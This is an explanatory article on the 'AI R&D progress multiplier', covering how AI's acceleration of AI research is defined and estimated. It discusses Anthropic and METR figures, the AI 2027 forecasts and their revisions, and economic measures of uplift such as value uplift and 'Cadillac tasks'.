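# The AI R&D progress multiplier: how much faster a developer advances with AI than without it

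## How an AI developer turns staff and computing power into better models

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much artificial intelligence speeds up AI research and development (R&D). It is the ratio of how fast a developer advances with AI to how fast it would advance without AI. A company that gets as far in one month as it would have in three months without AI has a multiplier of 3, usually written 3x.

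Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, was the subject of several such figures in 2026. Its own *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer there added 8x as much code per day as in 2024, and that the median respondent to a staff poll estimated producing about 4x as much output as without AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2x as fast as a year earlier. These figures measure different things: the quantity of code, researchers' own estimates of their output, and the speed at which the models improve. They can all be true of the same company at the same time because of how a developer makes a better model.

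### From an idea to a trained model

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, divides AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out. Choosing experiments covers coming up with ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results. Carrying them out covers writing the code, running it and watching for problems.

A researcher might suspect that filtering more low-quality web pages out of the training text would produce a better model. Coming up with the idea takes only staff time. Writing the code for the filter takes more staff time, unless an AI agent writes it. The team then trains a very small model to find bugs, then larger models with and without the new filter to compare them. These test runs use experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas.

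People then have to judge from the results whether the filter helped or one run did better by chance, and whether the gain will hold in a much bigger model. If the gain looks real and likely to hold, the team repeats the test at a larger scale. A filter that keeps passing these tests is used in the final training run, the long and expensive computation that produces the model customers will use. The computing power for that run is called training compute.

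A large developer runs many of these cycles at once. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, each team does about one small training run a week, with tiny warm-up runs in between. While one team writes code or studies its results, the chips run another team's experiments. Each project alternates between staff work and training runs, so faster coding shortens the time spent coding but leaves the wait for a training run about as long as before.

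Their sketch also puts most of the computing power into the big training run, but spending data suggest otherwise. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024 and that roughly 10% of it paid for the final runs of released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are about 23% and 12%. The rest paid for experiments, but also for training runs of unreleased models and the generation of artificial training data. The estimates measure spending rather than calculations, and experiments get fewer calculations per dollar because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time. Even so, experiments probably take a far larger share of a developer's computing budget than in the 2025 sketch, and a shortage of computing power for them could hold up research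 however fast the staff work.

AI helps with some parts of the cycle much more than others. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. It was also good at running experiments towards a goal that somebody else had set. In one standing test, a model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52x in April 2026, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. (Anthropic warns against reading this as a speedup of real training.)

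Choosing what to do next was harder for the models. Anthropic asked its models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Meanwhile, so much more code was arriving that human review had become a bottleneck.

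### Algorithmic progress, effective compute and overall progress

If the new filter lets the laboratory train an equally good model with less compute, it counts as algorithmic progress. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, through better algorithms or better data. The post's preferred term is "software progress", since much of the gain may come from the data and not from algorithms in the strict sense. The two terms mean the same thing here.

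The saving can also go into a better model instead of a cheaper one. Researchers express this with the notion of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

Suppose a laboratory trains this year's best model with 4x as much compute as last year's, while better methods and data make training 3x more efficient. Its effective compute has grown 4 × 3 = 12x. To build the new model with last year's methods, the laboratory would have needed 12x last year's training compute.

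Overall progress is the combined improvement in models from all sources, including larger training runs and better methods. In the example, overall progress is the 12x and algorithmic progress is the 3x. These gains multiply from year to year, so a laboratory that doubles its rate of overall progress achieves 12x in six months and 12 × 12 = 144x in a year, not 24x. Because the gains multiply, each source's share is calculated with logarithms. Since log 12 = log 4 + log 3, training compute accounts for about 56% of the year's overall progress and algorithms for 44%. Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly assumed in 2025 that training compute accounted for about half of current progress.

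Some writers, such as Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, measure overall progress by effective compute. The alternative is to track models' test scores. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) names two common measures of this kind, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and says that both have flaws. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests.

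All of these quantities are hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. They note that a fuller account would look at more than this one modest target. For software progress as a whole, the Epoch AI newsletter post gives its writer's best guess, not an official Epoch AI estimate, of around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. The error bars on the earlier estimates it collects are wider still, from about 1.1x to 300x.

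One difficulty is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. The same post describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3x more efficient in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26x more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If this pattern is general, the 4x and the 3x in the example are not independent, because some of the efficiency gain appears only when the training run grows. Multiplying the two is still the standard method, but algorithmic progress and scale are harder to separate than the formula suggests.

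### Why a developer's records lack the rate without AI

A quantity is counterfactual when it depends on what would have happened under conditions that never came about. The progress multiplier is a fraction of which only the top half is a matter of fact:

progress multiplier = rate of progress with AI ÷ rate the same developer would have without it

Anthropic can check its records for when each model finished training, how it scored, how much computing power it took and how many people the company employed. But its staff had Claude in 2026, so it has no record of how the company would have done that year without it.

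Using the same company at an earlier date as a substitute can overstate or understate AI's effect. Records are good enough to calculate a before-and-after ratio, which is the present rate of progress divided by the earlier one. But between the two dates the company has also bought chips and hired people, which would have sped it up anyway, and used up some of the easier ideas, which slows it down.

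METR's work at Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal test results, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it only tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Much of the confidential evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

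A developer can also estimate the missing rate by asking staff to imagine the same work without AI, though people do not seem to be very good at this. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the small sample, the framing of the questions, and earlier METR research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than its 4x estimate.

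A controlled experiment would be better. For single tasks, researchers can give AI to some people but not others and compare how long they take. It is hard to see how this would work for a whole company. A team without AI would still use code, data and findings that colleagues had produced with it, and no leading developer is likely to give up AI for a year to measure the slowdown.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

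The quantities that people measure, or guess at, lie along a chain:

speed on tasks → output of researchers → algorithmic progress → overall progress

Each arrow also depends on something other than AI's help. Writing code much faster speeds up only the coding part of a researcher's job, which is why Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cautions that 8x more code does not mean 8x more research. Researchers who get more done still need experiment compute to test their ideas, and they face diminishing returns, since each further improvement tends to take more effort than the last. Overall progress comes from training compute as well as algorithmic progress, and training compute grows mainly because the company pays for more chips.

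Cunningham and colleagues put the later part of the chain into a formal model. Without the symbols, it has two core relations:

- New algorithmic gains depend on the research staff, the capability of the AI that helps them, experiment compute, the computing power that runs the AI helpers, and the gains already made.
- The capability of a model depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data.

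The relations form a loop, since a more capable model can help find the next algorithmic gains. The statement "AI made us 3x faster" is incomplete unless it is clear which step sped up, because a multiplier can apply to any step and there is no reason to expect the same number at each.

Anyone who defines a progress multiplier makes three choices, explicitly or implicitly. The first is what counts as progress, such as algorithmic progress alone or overall progress. The second is the counterfactual baseline, the imagined world used for comparison. In that world, staff might have no AI tools or only the weaker tools of a few years ago, and the laboratory might or might not have hired more people to compensate. The third is which inputs stay the same in both worlds. For example, AI tools run on chips, so someone has to decide whether the laboratory without those tools can use the chips for experiments.

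Forecasters care about the answers because progress will outpace past trends if AI speeds up its own development. Their results can depend heavily on how they model this effect. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which replaced the AI 2027 forecasting models, put the median date for the full automation of coding roughly three to five years later. The main cause was a new treatment of how AI automates AI research, which changed the forecasters' views more than all the new empirical evidence since April 2025.

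Evaluators are concerned about the speed of AI progress itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, possibly with enormous consequences for national security and society.

Some developers have tied their own safety rules to the multiplier. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's description of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra,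 who also works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded from the published report that the company already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Because the estimates are close to 2x, the choice of baseline can determine whether the rule applies.

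## The AI 2027 definition: weeks without AI that equal one week with it

Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the progress multiplier to forecast how long AI systems would take to get from outcoding the best human programmers to outperforming people at every cognitive task, while doing more and more of the research themselves. For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, then used the multiplier to represent how much AI would speed up the work.

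Their definition compares two versions of the leading AI developer. One uses AI to speed up its algorithmic progress, as it normally would, and the other may not. Neither may add much computing power. The multiplier is the value of N for which

algorithmic progress in N weeks without AI = algorithmic progress in 1 week with AI

"Without AI" means without AI systems newer than those of 2024. AI 2027, the scenario that the forecast supports, uses the same measure for its fictional leading company, OpenBrain. In early 2026, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, a multiplier of 1.5.

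The weeks include all parts of research, such as waiting for experiments to finish, so the multiplier belongs to the third step in the chain from faster tasks to faster overall progress.

The multiplier leaves out the gains from larger training runs. In the earlier example, the laboratory's methods and data became 3x more efficient in a year while its training compute grew 4x. If it would have needed two years to gain the same 3x without AI, its multiplier is 2. Dividing the gains after one year would give a different, wrong answer, because at an even pace the laboratory would have gained about 1.73x without AI, and 3 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1.73. Efficiency gains multiply, so the multiplier should be calculated from the times or from the logarithms of the gains: log 3 ÷ log 1.73 ≈ 2.

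The multiplier would be smaller if it also counted larger training runs. With 4x more training compute in both worlds, effective compute would have grown 12x with AI and 4 × 1.73 = 6.9x without it. Since log 12 ÷ log 6.9 is about 1.3, the same laboratory in the same year has a multiplier of 2 in algorithmic progress and 1.3 in overall progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar but rougher conversion. They doubled a survey's estimate of the speedup in overall progress to get the speedup in algorithmic progress, because they assumed that training compute supplied about half of current progress.

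### Rules for the imagined company

An appendix to the forecast adds several clarifications, which its authors admit seem inelegant. Most of them change the number.

The company without AI may still use models in what Kokotajlo and Lifland call a "static role". It can generate artificial training data with a model, train one model to imitate another, and use models as the subjects of its experiments. It cannot use AI to think of experiments, rank them, carry them out or improve the training process. For example, a model may write practice problems by a fixed recipe but may not improve the recipe. These exemptions make the company without AI faster than a complete ban would, so they lower the multiplier.

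The size of the imagined company matters even more. Suppose the laboratory with a multiplier of 2 dismisses half its researchers because AI now does their work. It still advances as fast as before with AI, but without AI the remaining researchers might need three years to do what the full staff would have done in two. The multiplier would then rise from 2 to 3 even though the AI had not changed. Buying chips could also raise the multiplier, because the forecasters expect AI to use abundant computing power better than people do.

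To prevent this, Kokotajlo and Lifland give every company the same baseline, which is the staff and computing power that OpenBrain would have if past growth had continued and nobody had automated any research. New recruits in this hypothetical workforce get time to learn the job. The version with AI has the same staff and computing power, plus the latest AI of the company being measured.

The multiplier then describes an AI system in a standard laboratory more than it describes a real company. This makes figures for different companies and dates easier to compare, but a company cannot apply the result to its own staff or calculate it from its own records alone. The forecasters were unsure whether they had chosen the right balance and invited better suggestions.

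The definition allows computing power to grow by only about 1%, both in total and in the largest training run, and only for testing better algorithms. With a looser limit, the multiplier would include gains that came from more chips.

The definition also leaves unclear what counts as equal progress. A company that could produce code with very little effort would probably choose different projects, such as elaborate software around its models, which takes a lot of code but not much computing power. The company would therefore end up with different improvements with AI than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce these differences to one dimension without saying how. The choice could matter a good deal, because a company whose AI helped mainly with coding research might have a high multiplier on coding tests and a low one on everything else.

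### Why a high multiplier does not guarantee fast progress

The definition takes account of shortages of computing power but not of diminishing returns. This may seem odd, since every laboratory runs out of easy ideas. But the two versions of the company start from the same point, where the next improvement is equally hard to find. An equation from the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows why the difficulty cancels out. Slightly rearranged, it is

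growth rate of efficiency = research effort ÷ efficiency^β

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder as efficiency rises. At equal efficiency, both companies' research efforts are divided by the same number, so the ratio of their growth rates equals the ratio of their research efforts, whatever β is.

The multiplier is therefore a relative speed. AI 2027 gives the example of a model whose training cost halves every year with ordinary human research. If AI suddenly made research 100x faster, the cost would at first halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have reached the limits of what is possible after five to ten years, AI would reach them after about 18 to 37 days. Similarly, a 10x multiplier means doing the next ten years of human research in one year, and those ten years might have brought much less progress than the last ten did.

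The same facts can produce many different ratios. Suppose a laboratory without AI needs one year to double its efficiency, two more years to double it again, and four more for the third doubling.

| | Without AI | With AI at a constant 2x | With AI that improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years (2x) |
| Second doubling | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years (4x) |
| Third doubling | 4 years | 2 years | 0.5 years (8x) |
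| Total | 7 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |

With a constant multiplier of 2, every milestone arrives in half the time, despite the diminishing returns. But on any given date, the gap between the two laboratories is much smaller. After seven years, the one without AI has completed three doublings and the one with AI about 3.9, only 30% more. If the difficulty rises smoothly, the laboratory with AI is by then progressing only about 7% faster than the other, because it has moved on to harder problems. AI still doubles that laboratory's speed, which would fall by half if it lost AI at that point.

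In the last column, the AI improves as the research advances. The multiplier today is 2, but the laboratory reaches the third doubling 4.7x sooner than it would without AI. Diminishing returns widen the gap between these two figures because they put most of the work at the end, when the AI is strongest. If each doubling instead took one year without AI, the same improving AI would cut three years to about 0.9, a factor of 3.4.

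Growing inputs have the opposite effect. If the staff, and with it the research effort, doubles every year with or without AI, the same three doublings take three years without AI and about 2.1 years with AI at a constant 2x, a ratio of only 1.4. Knowing only that AI doubles the rate of progress today is therefore not enough to tell how much sooner a distant milestone will arrive.

### The forecast multipliers of April 2025

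Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the multiplier at four milestones:

- A superhuman coder matches the company's best programmer but does coding tasks 30x faster. The company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the same for all AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than the best human.
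- An artificial superintelligence is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

The times below are medians for getting from each milestone to the next.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time to the next, humans only | Time to the next, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
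| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

(The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.)

In the first row, AI shortens four years to about four months, a factor of roughly 13. The factor is between the starting multiplier of 5 and the final multiplier of 25 because the forecast raises the multiplier gradually as the AI improves.

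The forecast accounts for diminishing returns in its estimates of how long each step would take humans alone. The 19-year estimate, for example, comes from a simple model in which each doubling of all research done so far brings the same proportional gain in AI's research ability. The forecasters assumed a stock of 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI first matched the company's median researcher. They expected the superhuman researcher to take another 5 years of human work, which would multiply the stock by 1.5, to 15 years. They defined the next step as twice as large, so the stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice, to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34 years, which is 19 more years of work. If the first step took 10 years instead of 5, the second would take 60.

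The multipliers come mostly from guesses and very small surveys. For the superhuman coder, the forecasters listed ways in which fast, cheap coding could help research, guessed a factor for each and multiplied the factors together. They got 5.8x and settled on 5x, far below the roughly 100x speedup of the coding itself. The same method gave 417x for the superhuman researcher, which they rejected as too high. They relied instead on two other estimates, 26x and 24x, which both drew on surveys of AI researchers. They acknowledged that the 417x result was also a reason to suspect that 5x was too high.

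For the 250x figure, eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. Their median answer for skill at choosing and interpreting experiments was 3.25x. The step to a superintelligent researcher is two such jumps, or about 10x, which raises the multiplier from 25x to 250x. Another factor of 8, lowered by judgement from a larger number, gives the 2,000x.

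The definition begins to fail once AI makes discoveries that people could never make unaided, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expected to happen eventually. No number of weeks without AI would then equal one week with it, so the multiplier would be infinite. They were not sure how to handle this, and suggested reading extremely large multipliers as a loose average over fields in which people could eventually catch up and fields in which they never would.

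### The survey of four researchers

In late 2024, the forecasters asked four researchers at leading AI companies to estimate the current multiplier on algorithmic progress for their whole company, and reported a median of about 1.15x. A later list of answers, collected between November 2024 and March 2025, had five entries: 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest came from someone who had left the leading AI companies.

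The AI 2027 website nevertheless showed 1.05x for December 2024, rising to 1.13x for April 2025. In an online discussion after the scenario came out, a reader said the true multiplier was probably closer to 2x, citing conversations with researchers and engineers who reported large gains. The reader also asked how a survey result of about 1.2x had become 1.05x.

One of the forecasters replied that the survey and the website used slightly different baselines. The forecaster's main explanation, however, was that people overestimate the multiplier because they underestimate the gap between faster labour and faster progress. Answers to other survey questions suggested that at least two respondents had not understood the difference. The forecaster also gave some weight to the team's own judgement, could not recall the exact process behind the 1.05x, and described the early figures as rough guesses.

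The reader accepted part of this but worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5% after seeing the answers could hide a real signal. In one year, a company at 1.2x does what would take it about 62 weeks without AI, compared with less than 55 weeks at 1.05x. The forecaster has a good reason for a correction, but nothing in the survey shows how big it should be. Both sides thought it would be better to ask respondents how they got from their own speed to the company's progress, or to decide on the size of the correction before collecting the answers.

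### What the later models kept and changed

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* of December 2025 renamed the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". It replaces the separate guesses of the multiplier at each milestone with a calculation of research effort from coding labour, experiment compute and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

The new model also corrected a mistake in how AI 2027 had used the multiplier to date the superhuman coder. The earlier calculation assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, as if every doubling were equally hard. A multiplier that leaves out diminishing returns is reliable only when combined with a forecast of human progress that includes them. The takeoff forecast used one, but the superhuman coder calculation did not. That calculation also overestimated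 how much AI systems would help in the years before the milestone, partly because of a bug. Fixing these problems made the expected date about two years later, and treating experiment compute as a separate input added about one more year.

By its second-quarter 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind both models, relied most on a different figure, "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2x at the time and 20x at the point where a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Coding uplift measures an earlier step in the chain than AI software R&D uplift does, despite the similar name.

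The update also dropped the approximation that the present rate of progress equals the rate people would achieve without AI. This approximation had become less accurate as AI began to contribute noticeably. It also made the model's forecast for full automation of coding too early, because the model added AI's help to a rate that already included some of it.

The AI Futures Project judged that real progress was going about 70–90% as fast as in AI 2027. Progress lagged further behind the scenario on the multiplier than on the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the multiplier at the start of the scenario. The reader in 2025 had thought their original estimate was far too low.

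## Speeding up tasks: old tasks, new tasks and the value of the work

Coding uplift belongs to the first step in the chain, speed on tasks. It is not easy to define because programmers do different work with AI than without it. People who can build a piece of software in an afternoon build more software, including things they would never have started by hand. The time AI saves therefore depends on whether one looks at the work they did before they had AI or the work they do now.

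Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a technical note for METR, distinguish three quantities:

- The speedup on old tasks takes the work people would choose without AI, and divides the time it takes without AI by the time it takes with AI.
- The speedup on new tasks is the same ratio for the work people choose once they have AI. This includes everything they do in a typical day, not only the parts where they use AI.
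- Value uplift is the value of what people produce in a fixed time with AI, divided by the value of what they produce without it.

Cunningham and Whitfill show that, under some assumptions,

speedup on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ speedup on new tasks

They call all three "uplift". AI organisations use this word in conflicting ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI, for instance, has used it for differences between versions of a model.

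### One laboratory, three answers

Consider a new example, a laboratory whose researchers work ten-hour days. Without AI, they spend five hours coding and five hours on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. AI makes their coding 5x faster and does not help with the rest. One unit of either kind of work is the amount that takes an hour without AI. The two kinds combine with equal weights:

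value = √(coding × other work)

Without AI, a day contains 5 units of each kind and has a value of 5. With AI, the researchers do best if they still spend five hours on each. They now produce 25 units of coding and 5 of other work, with a value of √125, or about 11.2. (If they moved an hour from other work to coding, they would produce 30 units and 4 units, with a value of only about 11.0.)

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
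|---|---|---|
| Speedup on old tasks | 10 hours ÷ (1 + 5) hours | 1.67x |
| Value uplift | √125 ÷ √25 | 2.24x |
| Speedup on new tasks | (25 + 5) hours ÷ 10 hours | 3x |

METR calculates the same three measures for a software engineer who divides the day between documents and code changes. If AI made coding 2x faster, the results would be close, at 1.33x, 1.41x and 1.5x. At 20x, they would be 1.9x, 4.5x and 10.5x, so the choice of measure matters more as AI improves.

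Value uplift can also be expressed in time. Without AI, a researcher would need about 22.4 hours, half of them spent coding, to produce work as valuable as the present day's. Copying the present day's work exactly would take 30 hours, but nobody without AI would want to do that, because so much of the time would go into code that adds little value.

### Why value uplift lies between the two speedups

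In the general model, a person has T hours and can choose among any number of tasks. Doing a task once takes t hours, and the person does it x times. Each task has its own t and x, and the person chooses the x's that produce the most value in T hours. AI changes the time costs from t⁰ to t¹, so the best choice changes from x⁰ to x¹. With Σ for a sum over all tasks and u for value, the definitions are:

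speedup on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ ÷ Σ t¹x⁰

speedup on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ ÷ Σ t¹x¹

value uplift = u(x¹) ÷ u(x⁰)

The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and likewise for any other multiple.

Value uplift is at least as large as the speedup on old tasks:

1. Call the speedup on old tasks A. The old tasks fill T hours without AI, so they take T ÷ A hours with it.
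2. With AI, the person could therefore do A times as much of every old task in T hours. That would be worth A times the old value.
3. The person chooses the new tasks instead, and always makes the best choice available. The new value must therefore be at least A times the old one.

It is at most as large as the speedup on new tasks:

1. Call the speedup on new tasks B. The new tasks fill T hours with AI, so they would take B × T hours without it.
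2. Without AI, the person could therefore do a fraction 1 ÷ B of every new task in T hours. That would be worth the new value divided by B.
3. Without AI, the person chooses the old tasks instead. The old value must therefore be at least the new value divided by B, so value uplift cannot exceed B.

In the example, researchers with AI could do 1.67 times as much of each old task, for a value of 8.3, but they can raise the value to 11.2 by coding more. Without AI, they could do a third of each task in the new day, for a value of 3.7, but they can raise the value to 5 by coding less.

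Economists have known these inequalities since Konüs proved them for the cost of living in 1924. To measure a fall in the cost of living, a statistician can price the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. The old basket understates the gain from lower prices because people switch to goods that have become cheap. The new basket overstates it because people would not have bought those goods at the old prices. Here, time takes the place of income, and the hours each task takes replace the prices of goods. In the laboratory, the time needed for a day's work has fallen by 40% when measured with the old tasks and by 67% when measured with the new ones. The true fall is 55%.

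The inequalities can fail if their assumptions don't hold. For example, if a researcher's tenth experiment is worth less than the first, doing twice as much work produces less than twice the value. Suppose value were the fourth root of the product of coding and other work, rather than the square root. The laboratory's researchers would make the same choices, but value would rise only 1.50x, which is less than the speedup on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill avoid this problem with an alternative definition that measures value in time, as in the 22.4 hours above, and still gives 2.24x.

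In practice, people may not choose well. METR points out that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. They may also spend time on AI tools now to be faster later. If such effects were large enough, the speedup could even be smaller on new tasks than on old ones.

### How easily one kind of work replaces another

Where value uplift falls between the two speedups depends on how well extra code can make up for less of everything else. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for this:

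value uplift = (1 − s + s × g^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here s is the share of time that people spend on coding without AI, and g is the speedup of coding. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how readily people replace one kind of work with the other when its time cost falls. At ε = 1 the formula becomes g^s, which is the √5 of the example. Other elasticities give very different results for the same laboratory, even though AI still makes coding 5x faster:

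| Elasticity of substitution | Hours of coding per day with AI | Speedup on old tasks | Value uplift | Speedup on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.7 | 1.67x | 1.67x | 1.67x |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.67x | 1.91x | 2.24x |
| 1 (the example) | 5 | 1.67x | 2.24x | 3x |
| 2 | 8.3 | 1.67x | 3x | 4.33x |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10 | 1.67x | 5x | 5x |

The second column can help identify which row applies because, as Cunningham notes, the elasticity can be inferred from the time shares before and after AI. If a laboratory's researchers spend fewer hours coding than they used to, one of the upper rows probably applies, unless their work has changed for some other reason.

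Economists can often ignore substitution because of Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, the percentage gain in total output from a small improvement is the share of time spent on the improved task multiplied by the percentage gain in productivity on that task. Cunningham calculates that a 1.1x speedup on half of someone's work raises output by 4.8% to 5.0% for any elasticity of substitution from 0 to 2. With a 5x speedup on a tenth of the work, the range is 8.7% to 40%, so the theorem is of little help with large speedups unless one also assumes an elasticity.

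Tamkin and McCrory estimated in 2025 that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time these tasks took by 80%. With an elasticity of 1, this implies a productivity gain of about 17%, or 0.11 × ln 5. METR thinks this is probably too high. The 80% comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude, while the 11% comes from broad categories in a database of occupations. A translator may save 80% of the time on the paragraphs they give to Claude but much less on other work in the same category. If people shift towards the quickest requests within each category, a large measured speedup can come with a very small gain in value.

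Kwa started from the quantity of code instead of the speed of coding. If Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI and now produce 8x as much equally good code, their output is √8 ≈ 2.83x as valuable in the model with an elasticity of 1. Other elasticities hardly change this. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would spend less time coding, so coding must have become about 23x faster to produce that much code, and their output is 2.75x as valuable. With an elasticity of 3, they would code almost all day, so a speedup of 4.2x is enough, and their output is 3.07x as valuable.

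The assumption that the code is equally good is shakier. Kwa also considered a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code and needs 1.83x as many lines to do the same thing, which lowers the result to between 1.84x and 2.08x. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents is about 2.5x, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

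### Cadillac tasks

METR calls the worst case "Cadillac tasks". These are tasks that were not worth the time they took without AI, but that people do now because AI has made them quicker. Cunningham compares AI to being offered a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than to a price cut on all cars. Someone who now buys the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price, which they were never willing to pay.

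One of *Formal Uplift*'s two writers began building personal apps when Claude became able to produce a working one in a single attempt. Each would previously have taken months. Cunningham and Whitfill think this doesn't mean his productivity rose enormously, because he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

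A calculation modeled on one by METR shows how much such tasks can distort the numbers. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would take 30x as long without AI, and gets no help from AI with anything else. The week's work would take 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the speedup on new tasks is 3.9x, while the speedup on old tasks is 1x.

The website must be worth at least 4 hours of ordinary work, or the researcher would have done that work instead. It must be worth less than 120 hours, or it would have been worth building without AI. Value uplift could therefore be anything from 1x to 3.9x. If the website is worth as much as one ordinary 8-hour day, the uplift is (36 + 8) ÷ 40 = 1.1x.

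Some evidence suggests that Cadillac tasks are common. In an internal survey, Anthropic found that 27% of the work its staff did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. METR (2026) examined eight code changes by one member of its staff and counted 3.5 that this person would not have made without AI. Those 3.5 changes accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. The sample is tiny, but a measure that counts these additional changes in full could nearly double this person's apparent speedup.

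### Estimates from transcripts and surveys

The same METR analysis used records of 5,305 sessions in which seven METR technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time each person spent and got ratios from about 1.5x to 13x for the seven people. Epoch AI has similarly asked a language model how many hours one engineer would need to produce a finished code change without any AI tools.

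These speedups are for new tasks, and only those where people chose to use the agent. The speedup over a whole day is lower. In METR's example, a researcher who codes for four hours at 4x and spends four hours in meetings has a speedup of 2.5x for the day. When METR checked 34 of the language model's time estimates, they also tended to be longer than people's. METR therefore treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on how much more productive the staff had become.

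The person with the highest ratio averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between one and about one and a half. Running several agents may be a much better way to work, or it may just let people finish more low-value tasks. It is impossible to tell which from the transcripts, because they show what people made but not its value.

METR tried to get at value directly in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. One question was about speed, meaning how much less time tasks take with AI. Three others were about value:

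- How many months would it have taken, without AI, "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- If the team had to replace the respondent with people of the same skills and knowledge who had no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire"?
- What fraction of the value would the respondent have produced without AI? METR intended the answer to be roughly 1 divided by the answer to the question about months.

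The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. This fits the theory that value uplift is lower than the speedup on new tasks, though METR had expected an even larger gap. On one value question, the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025 (recalled), 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027 (predicted).

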